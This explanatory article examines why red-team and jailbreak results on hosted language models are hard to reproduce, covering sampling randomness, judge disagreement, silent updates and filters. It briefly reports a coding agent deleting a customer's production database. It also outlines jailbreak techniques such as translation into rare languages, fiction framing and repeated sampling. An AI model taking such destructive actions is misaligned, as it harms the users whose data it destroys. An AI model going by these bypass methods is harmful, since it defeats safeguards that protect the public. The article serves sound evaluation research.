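# Why red-team results on closed, changing AI models are hard to reproduce and diagnose

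## What it means to repeat a red-team result

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or break its rules. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from a Prussian tabletop exercise of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to the security teams that attack a computer network on its owner's behalf. People who red-team a language model mostly type requests that its operator, the company that runs the system and can change it, trained it to refuse. They vary the wording to find an input that gets the model to comply, which they call a jailbreak.

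In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a tester finds a jailbreak on Monday and sends the prompt and reply to the operator. On Thursday the operator's staff try the same prompt twice and get a refusal each time. The attack may work only one time in fifty, and the tester got lucky. The company may have tightened a filter on Tuesday for unrelated reasons. Or the tester's request may have gone to a different model from the one the staff used. The tester can't tell which explanation is right, and neither can the staff unless the operator logged exactly what was running on Monday.

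In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what they claimed was a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic examined the examples and answered that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information already available in public sources. Someone using Fable 5 can receive another model's output, because the service automatically falls back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 on sensitive topics such as cybersecurity. In its statement to SecurityWeek, Anthropic did not say whether this fallback explains the outputs it said were not from Fable 5.

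According to the news site CyberScoop, jailbreak reports from Amazon and another researcher alarmed the Trump administration, and a Commerce Department decision then led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for all users. Some security experts objected that nobody had shown a real bypass.

### The model and the served system

Strictly, a language model is a set of weights, the numbers that turn input text into output text. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights from a training run. Users of a closed model have no direct access to the weights. They use a served system, which is everything that produces the answer: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the operator puts before the user's text), filters on inputs and outputs, routing that sends a request to one model or another, stored memory, and the software that runs it all.

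Microsoft's red team draws much the same distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team sorts the products it attacked into models, which typically sit behind a cloud endpoint, and systems, which are assistants or other applications with a model built in. They warn that an attack aimed only at the model may not work on the product.

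Several served systems can also use the same weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5 with a setting that spends parallel computation on each answer. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for Pro, but it tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. The card's results come from offline evaluations unless it states otherwise, so a user who tries to match a published figure in the live app may be measuring something else. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) organised an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI around this distinction between a model and the systems that serve it. The vendor's safety training is part of the weights, so it is present wherever that version of the model is used. The API, the interface through which other programs send requests,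 can add its own filters, and the consumer app is another separate system.

Outside testers usually have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six published exercises and found that even teams of hand-picked experts mostly worked through an API, though operators sometimes gave them a version without safety guardrails. A tester with black-box access can see that an answer changed, but not which part of the served system changed it.

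### Why a software bug is easier to repeat

A bug report for ordinary software typically lists the version of the program, the input, and the crash that resulted. A colleague who installs the same version and gives it the same input will usually see the same crash. There are exceptions, such as bugs that depend on timing, but that version of the program doesn't change, and anyone with a copy can keep it.

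Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported accidents involving AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. Their paper, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compares their method with CVE-Genie, a tool that rebuilds published software vulnerabilities. CVE-Genie rebuilt 428 of 841, so software vulnerabilities are also hard to reproduce. But unlike the result of a software exploit, the result of an agent accident depends on a model's choices. One of the rebuilds copies an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. Current models destroyed the data in about half of the sessions. Someone who ran that rebuild only once could have missed the failure, even in an offline environment that the researchers had built and could hold fixed.

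A finding on a served system often lacks other parts of a good bug report, such as the version. Operators publish version names of different kinds. A snapshot is a dated identifier meant to denote one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a model name that the operator can point to a newer version. But even a snapshot doesn't identify the filters and routing around the model. Reports also get versions wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or the model's name.

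The input may be missing too. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and the organisers of only three had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. One of Microsoft's published case studies lists the system under attack as "State-of-the-art LLM". Red teams have decent reasons to withhold such details, since publishing a working jailbreak is risky, but without them a second team cannot rerun the attack.

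### A notation for one attack

It helps to write a single attack as a formula:

`outcome = J(S_t(x, m, e))`

| Symbol | Meaning | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| x | The input, including earlier turns of the same conversation | The tester |
| m | Stored state, such as memory from earlier conversations | The tester in part, the operator in full |
| e | Randomness in how the system produces an answer | Mostly out of the tester's hands |
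| S_t | The system served at time t | The operator |
| J | The judge: the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure | Whoever scores the test |

Memory is part of the served system, but it has its own letter in the notation because two people using the same service in the same minute can have different things stored.

The formula doesn't list the training data or the training run separately, but both affect S_t because they produced the model's weights. A tester with black-box access can see neither, so contamination can spoil a test without anyone noticing. Contamination means that the training data included the test prompts or close copies of them. The model may then refuse those exact prompts but comply with the same request in different words.

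A tester repeats a result by running the recorded attack again on the system of the same name, and reproduces it if the repeat gives the reported result within statistical error. Anyone who has the prompt can repeat a result while the service lasts. But a repeat at a later time t′ yields J′(S_t′(x, m′, e′)), and only x is certain to be the same. If the outcome differs, a change in J, S, m or e could be the cause, and the tester has only one observation with which to tell them apart. In the invented case, luck is a change in e, and both the tightened filter and the different model are changes in S.

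The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about S, which model had written the outputs, and partly about J, what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, and that coaxing the model to continue after a refusal is a well-known limitation of nearly all such models. Such coaxing is a jailbreak under the ordinary definition given earlier. Two judges using these different definitions can therefore correctly record different outcomes for the same transcript.

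Since e varies, a result that others can check has to be a rate. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of goals or of attempts on which the judge scores the attack as successful, and a report has to state which of the two it means. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten goals and the attack succeeds exactly once per goal, the success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. Some reports give no rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that one vision model "often complied" when the instruction was inside an image, which is useful to know, but a second team would need a number to compare with its own results.

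### Four meanings of "continually adapting"

When people say that hosted language models continually adapt, they may mean any of four things, some much more common than others.

Operators routinely update their systems. A new checkpoint, a rewritten system prompt or a stricter filter creates a new S_t, sometimes under the old name. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that the operator does not disclose for a named version and date. Drift is the broader term for any change over time in how a served system responds to the same inputs. Testers may also see several versions of a model during a campaign, and the version affects what they find, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the company's safety documentation for that model, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, examined two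 pre-release checkpoints in April 2026 with the content filters off. Those checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the publicly released version.

Operators also commonly fix the flaws that testers report, so a test can itself trigger an update that blocks the attack others will want to repeat. CERT/CC, which publishes notices of security flaws, described two jailbreaks that affected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other services, and recorded that vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". With Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests, against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases; the blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. An attempt to repeat Amazon's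 attack on the redeployed model will therefore probably fail, but that failure would not show whether Amazon's report was accurate.

Memory changes a model's context but not its weights. Many consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, can store details about a user and add them to later conversations, so the same prompt from the same person may be processed with a different context a week later. When a program calls a model through an API, the model generally receives only the context that the program sends, unless the developer has added a memory.

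The remaining meaning is training the weights on live use, which is what people tend to picture when they hear that a chatbot "learns from its users". Ordinarily, conversations do not alter a hosted language model's weights. An operator may collect conversations and train a later version on them, but then the change arrives as an update, after a delay and for everybody who uses the new version. A service could technically change its weights while people are using it. This is probably rare among today's large chatbots, but a tester with black-box access cannot rule it out for any of them.

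### How long a finding lasts

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry. Its published account concludes that a red-team exercise captures the state of a model at one moment. The exercise can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and CSET complains that people often treat it as a guarantee. According to the account, results may differ from one round to the next because the model has changed, its guardrails have improved, or the red team has new members, who try different inputs.

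A single successful attack shows that S_t fails for at least one combination of x, m and e. A record with no successes shows only that the inputs testers tried did not succeed when they tried them. Both results apply only to time t. If a jailbreak worked in March and the system refuses it in May, the March finding still stands, provided that the record establishes which system answered and how the judge scored the response. However, the March finding does not show that the system is still weak in May.

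The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration issue kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. AISI therefore had a result only for the earlier safeguards.

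If the system has not changed, failed repeats give measurable evidence about how often an attack works. Wang and colleagues use the 95% Wilson upper bound, a standard limit on how high the true success rate could be given the test results. For no successes in n tries, it equals z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. Zero successes in 15 tries is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and zero in 30 with up to about 11%. An operator who enters a reported prompt 15 times, gets 15 refusals and replies "could not reproduce" has good evidence against an attack that works half the time, but an attack that works one time in ten would also produce 15 refusals about one time in five.

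## Why repeats differ even when the system has not changed

Suppose the operator in the Monday and Thursday example changed nothing in between. The staff could still get two refusals to a prompt that worked for the tester. S and x are the same and m may be empty, but the randomness e differs at every attempt. The tester and the staff may also judge the replies differently.

### How sampling can turn a refusal into an answer

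A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the weights yield a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. For a token i with score z_i, the probability is

`P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

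Suppose a prompt has only two plausible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token's score is 2 points higher. With the same weights and prompt, at a temperature of 1 the model starts to answer in about 12% of attempts. At 0.5 it does so in 1.8%, and at 2 in 27%.

The first few tokens matter most. Each token the software draws becomes part of the input for the next step, so nearly all the likely continuations of a refusal's opening are refusals too, while those of an agreeable opening are mostly answers. Some jailbreaks use this by telling the model how to begin its reply. A model can still change course partway through, but an unusual draw at the first token generally has a much larger effect than one at the three-hundredth, which may only swap one adjective for another.

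Software makes these draws with a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can fix the seed to repeat the draws. Users of a hosted service often can't, and even with a fixed seed, another source of variation would remain.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Testers who want repeatable output usually set the temperature to 0, which makes the software choose the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). Hosted services often still give different answers to the same prompt, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

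Computers store a model's scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. The size of the rounding error depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

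These models usually run on a GPU, a type of chip whose cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that the programs that run a language model almost never let this order affect a sum. It therefore rejects the explanation many engineers had given for the differences, that the additions might also happen in an unpredictable order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result matched to the last bit.

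The batch size does vary. A server processes requests from several users together because that is much more efficient, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. In a small batch, for instance, a kernel may divide one sum among several cores that would otherwise sit idle, then add up the parts. A user's scores can therefore change in their last digits depending on how many other people are using the service at the same time. The server would give exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user can see or control what everyone else is sending. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts this explanation and applies the lab's remedy to SGLang, another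 serving program.

A shift in the last digits changes the answer only when the top two tokens have almost the same score, which happens fairly often over a long answer. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

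The lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. They were also slower. On a smaller Qwen model running on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the kernels. The lab had not put much effort into speed, so the gap may shrink. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that such kernels add a fixed cost to all of a server's work, however little of it needs to be repeatable. The cruder fix, which is to stop grouping requests as they arrive, severely cuts the amount of work a server can do. An operator therefore has a financial reason to leave the variation in, and a tester with black-box access can't take it out. (Outright serving bugs can change answers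 too, but those are faults in S.)

The Feynman answers diverged late, at a point where either of two phrasings was acceptable. For the same effect to turn a refusal into an answer, the model would have to be almost equally likely to refuse or answer, probably within the first few tokens. The lab didn't test for that.

### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured refusal flips in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak added. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counts as a flip at a given temperature if its five responses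 did not all get the same label.

| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

At temperature 0, Llama produced the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Most of the variation in wording evidently did not change whether the model refused, since Qwen 2.5's text varied for more than 80% of requests and its labels for 9% (81 requests). At least nine of those 81 flips came from the judge rather than the model, because the judge gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 requests where all five Qwen 2.5 responses were identical. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

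The flip rate also depends on how the study counted flips. A request counts as flipped if even one of its five labels differs from the others, so the same model would have a higher rate with more seeds. Some flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

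Flips were much more common for some requests than for others. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. On Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but it makes sense that a model's responses vary most where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear. A reported jailbreak is likely to be near such a line too, because testers keep rewording a request until the model complies.

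Larsen also checked how often a single response agrees with the majority of several. For Llama, judged by a larger Llama model, a single response matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Across temperatures, it matched the majority of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. These figures are slightly inflated because the single response is itself one of the votes. A bigger problem is that the majority is the wrong standard for red teams. If a model complies with a dangerous request in three of 20 attempts, its majority label is "refusal", and a tester who tries once and gets a refusal counts as correct.

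All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen warns that larger or closed models may be more or less stable, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a hosted service. The Feynman experiment shows that numerical variation also affects a model about 20 times the size of the largest of these, but that experiment involved no refusals. Larsen's study also can't explain why the four models differ from one another. The cause could be their safety training or even chance differences between training runs.

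### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A red team usually wants to know whether a system ever complies, and how often. Suppose an attack works with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of K attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, so the probability of at least one success is

`P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K`

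Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work this out for p = 0.01. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but within 90 attempts the probability of a success is about 60%. An attacker who can keep pressing the button doesn't need a good attack. Larsen's data point the same way: among 454 pairs of a request and a model where the model complied at least once, the median expected number of queries to the first compliance was two. (That figure leaves out every pair in which the model never complied.)

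A low success rate also makes a reported attack hard to confirm. By the same formula, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of failing in all of 20 repeats. The operator's staff would need about 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

If an attack fails in all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate p is roughly 3/n. The bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 15 or 30 failures, 3/n is close to the Wilson bounds given earlier. To claim that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row.

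Comparing two dates takes more attempts than people tend to expect. Say an attack worked 20% of the time in March and the operator believes the rate is now 10%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), is

`n per date ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, this comes to 196, or roughly 200 attempts per date. With only 20 attempts per date, the date with the lower true rate would have at least as many successes as the other about one time in four. Smaller differences require many more attempts, and telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 per date.

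All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if the service remembers earlier attempts or reacts to them. It also assumes that the success probability p is the same for every goal. Suppose an attack on 100 goals succeeds in 1% of attempts. If every goal has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 60 goals will have been achieved at least once after 90 attempts each. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the success rate per attempt is still 1%, but only one goal will have been achieved. A report therefore needs the counts for each goal, because the overall rate can't distinguish these cases.

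### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of jailbreaks are unsound. They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures the quantity it stands for. Meeting both requires defining success, describing the range of harmful requests the test is supposed to represent, and stating the test conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources.

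Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an older attack called GCG. Their method keeps the request the same and varies the sampling settings. They generated 392 responses per goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG, they generated only one response per goal. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

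Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. Larsen's models also complied least often at temperature 1, where their labels were least stable. A tester can therefore find more failures by raising the temperature, even when the system is no more likely to fail on each attempt.

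They then compared plain repetition with jailbreak methods. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, in which the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but a paper that reports best-of-50 results for a new jailbreak should show that it beats sending the unmodified request 50 times.

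Red-team test sets may include requests that are not clearly harmful, and a high success rate on such a set is weak evidence that a system is unsafe. Some of Chu and colleagues' "harmful" requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps or asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly allowed.

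Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. On Vicuna-7B, one of the models, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and an attack that wraps the request in fiction succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request, from five separate searches, while the fiction attack had one. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five responses and limited the rewriting attack to a single search, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. They changed the number of searches and the number of responses together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the reversal. They also ran each version only once and do not claim statistical significance.

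### How the judge changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues scored their responses with three judges. The simplest counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The third, a larger language model called Qwen3-30B, follows published instructions to check for refusal and then rate how specific and convincing the answer is. All figures in this table are rates by goals.

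| Judge | Attack using rarely spoken languages, three models | Fiction attack, three models | Unmodified requests, 100 attempts each, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.7% | 37.3% | 50% |

The language attack translates a request into languages such as Zulu or Hmong, then translates the reply back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read one set of 50 replies, they found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. These replies contain no refusal phrase, so the simplest judge counts them as jailbreaks. The classifier gave the fiction attack its zero, so no judge in the table is consistently stricter than the others.

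The last column shows why the number of attempts matters when repeating an attack. When asked once, Llama 2 refused all 50 of these requests, according to all three judges. When asked 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software the researchers used, it gave an apparent success on every request or on half of them, depending on the judge. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, by personal judgement. The rise is probably largely real, but some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified.

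Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake, just as they give an attacker more chances to succeed, so a judge that is accurate enough for single attempts may be useless for best-of-90 results. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, then within 90 attempts it will flag at least one response for about 60% of goals, even on a system that never complies. This follows from the earlier formula, with the judge's error rate in place of p.

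Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for single attempts. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is

`measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)`

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The same judge, with the same overall accuracy, therefore makes two equally vulnerable systems look different. They cite a real case in which two common judges often mistook a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 for a harmful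 one. An operator could therefore shift a model's measured success rate by changing the style of its refusals, without changing how safe it is.

Judges that agree on most responses can still produce different rates of full compliance. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. But the Llama judge labelled 1,955 responses as full compliance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 2,915, about 50% more. Much of the agreement came from plain refusals, which made up most of the responses and which both judges labelled correctly.

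Even a judge that recognises an answer may not notice that it's wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 responses in which models gave a deliberately false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods counted 57% to 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. The paper's own method, which splits an answer into steps, checks each against web sources and then checks their order, still counted 42%. Some of the answers in that 42% may be correct, because the paper did not independently verify that every answer was wrong. In samples of earlier "successes" from four public benchmarks, limited to answers with ordered steps, the method rejected 22% to 51% in three benchmarks and none in the fourth.

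Those rejections are disagreements with the older labels, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that each one was an error. If the system should have refused a request outright, such as one about biological weapons, a red team can reasonably count even a wrong answer as a failure. It can also reasonably count only answers that would work. Either way, the team needs to settle on one definition before scoring and keep the raw responses, so that a second team can rescore them under the other.

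The judge may also change between the original test and the repeat. If it is a hosted model, it has its own sampling and updates, like the model being tested. Its operator may also withdraw it, and then the second team has to pick a substitute.

### Thirty attacks run again

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreak Foundry* that published attack success rates can often be reproduced, despite the many sources of variation. They built a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper. They used it to re-implement 30 attacks and ran each under settings matched to the original as closely as possible, including the target model, test set, attack parameters and definition of success.

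On average, the new rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, because overshoots and undershoots largely cancelled out. Ignoring the sign, the typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. Eighteen of the 30 were within five points. If an attack's true success rate is 84%, the average of the published rates, two separate runs of 50 goals each will differ by almost six points on average by chance. This comparison is rough, since some runs may have used more goals and both runs would normally use the same goals.

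Of the 30 attacks, 29 targeted models hosted by OpenAI (19 on GPT-4o, nine on GPT-4 and one on GPT-4.1), and the other targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were all closed systems, although they were old by October 2026. Most of the published success rates were above 80%, and an attack that works nearly every time is much easier to reproduce than one that works one time in fifty.

Two features of the procedure make a match more likely. When a result fell more than ten points short, the researchers had another AI agent look for mistakes and patch the code, but they did not do the same for results that came out too high. For six attacks with large shortfalls, this cut the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. The extra pass is reasonable because a shortfall may well mean a coding mistake, but it pushes the average upwards. The researchers also used GPT-4o as the judge where the original was unavailable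 or impractical, including for three papers in which people had done the scoring.

The papers alone often didn't give enough detail to reproduce the attacks. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared a version built from the paper's text with one built from both the text and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% with the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, the code raised the success rate by almost 49 percentage points. The code mostly supplied ordinary details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and the exact format of the prompts.

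Larsen's flips and the Foundry's close matches are compatible, because an average over many goals can stay the same while individual goals switch between success and failure. If 40 of 50 goals succeed in each of two runs, the rate has reproduced, yet several of the 40 may be different goals. The tester with a single jailbreak from Monday has no average to use. The Foundry also matched only the model's name and settings. Some of the original papers date from 2023, and an outsider can't confirm that the GPT-4 attacked then was the same served system as the GPT-4 tested later.

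## How operators change a system under an unchanged name

When a request arrives, the operator's software looks up the model name and passes the request through a chain of components that produces the reply. The operator can change almost any of these components while keeping the name the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides such changes into three groups. Model-layer changes affect the weights or the format in which servers store them. System-layer changes affect what surrounds the weights, such as filters and system prompts. Surface-layer changes are differences between the chatbot and the API.

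### One request, layer by layer

When a tester's program sends a jailbreak to a hosted model, the operator's software first looks up which model the requested name refers to. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it pointed the alias `gpt-5.6` to one of them, `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. If OpenAI later points the alias to another model, a tester's program that uses it will run as before but get its answers from the new model.

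A model name's format doesn't show whether the name is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, in the same format, is itself a snapshot with fixed weights. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation.

A router then decides where the request goes. It may choose between machines or between models, as when Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on sensitive topics. The operator can change the routing rules without changing either model.

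Operators can also change the input filter, usually a classifier, and can do so much faster than they can update the model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several versions of a filter at once and sends each customer's requests to one of them. Its operator can introduce a new version gradually and withdraw it instantly. Two testers on such a platform could face different filters at the same time, and a filter that blocked an attack one day could be gone the next.

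If the request passes, the software adds the system prompt, any stored memory and the output of tools such as web search. An operator can rewrite a line of the system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Search results may change even if the operator does nothing, because the web changes.

An operator can train a model's weights further and serve the new ones under the old name. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with `deepseek-v4-flash` in July 2026. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the new model had the same architecture and size and differed only in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation and what it refuses.

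Operators can also quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory and make it cheaper to run. The rounded weights give slightly different scores, which can change whether the model refuses a borderline request. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that several companies host. Together AI discloses that it serves the model in a four-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose its format.

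Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the operator can limit how much. In August 2026 DeepSeek gave users of its V4 models a choice of three effort levels. If an operator changed the default level, a tester who had left the setting alone would be testing a model that reasons for longer or shorter than before. This could raise or lower a jailbreak's success rate, and the direction is hard to predict. With more reasoning, a model may recognise a disguised request, or it may complete a harmful task that it would otherwise have got wrong.

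The serving software then samples the tokens, subject to the batching and rounding effects already described, and an output filter may replace or cut off the finished reply.

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. In the same document, it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. When a previously stable ID behaves unexpectedly, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update "the most likely cause". The promise is valuable but covers only part of the system that a red team attacks.

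### Why a new filter can reverse a result

For a jailbreak to succeed, it has to pass every layer that could stop it:

`P(success) = P(input passes) × P(model complies) × P(output passes)`

Each probability assumes that the attack has got through the layers before it. Suppose that a model complies with a certain prompt in 40% of attempts and that neither filter reacts to it. The attack success rate per attempt is then 40%. The operator then adds a classifier that blocks this prompt 99% of the time. The model still complies with 40% of the attempts that reach it, but the attack success rate falls to 0.01 × 40%, or 0.4%. If the operator's staff now send the prompt 100 times, they have about a 67% chance of seeing no successes.

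A filter can block an attack while leaving the weakness in the model's weights, so the attack can work again if the operator withdraws the filter or the request reaches the model by another route. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter. An attack could therefore work through one company and fail through the other on the same day, even if neither has updated its system.

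A prompt that always failed may also start working if an operator relaxes a filtering classifier because it blocked too many harmless requests. A tester would see a new jailbreak and might well attribute it to a new model.

### Why a seed doesn't hold the version fixed

In the earlier notation, a seed fixes e but not S_t. The software applies the same random numbers to whatever probabilities the current system produces.

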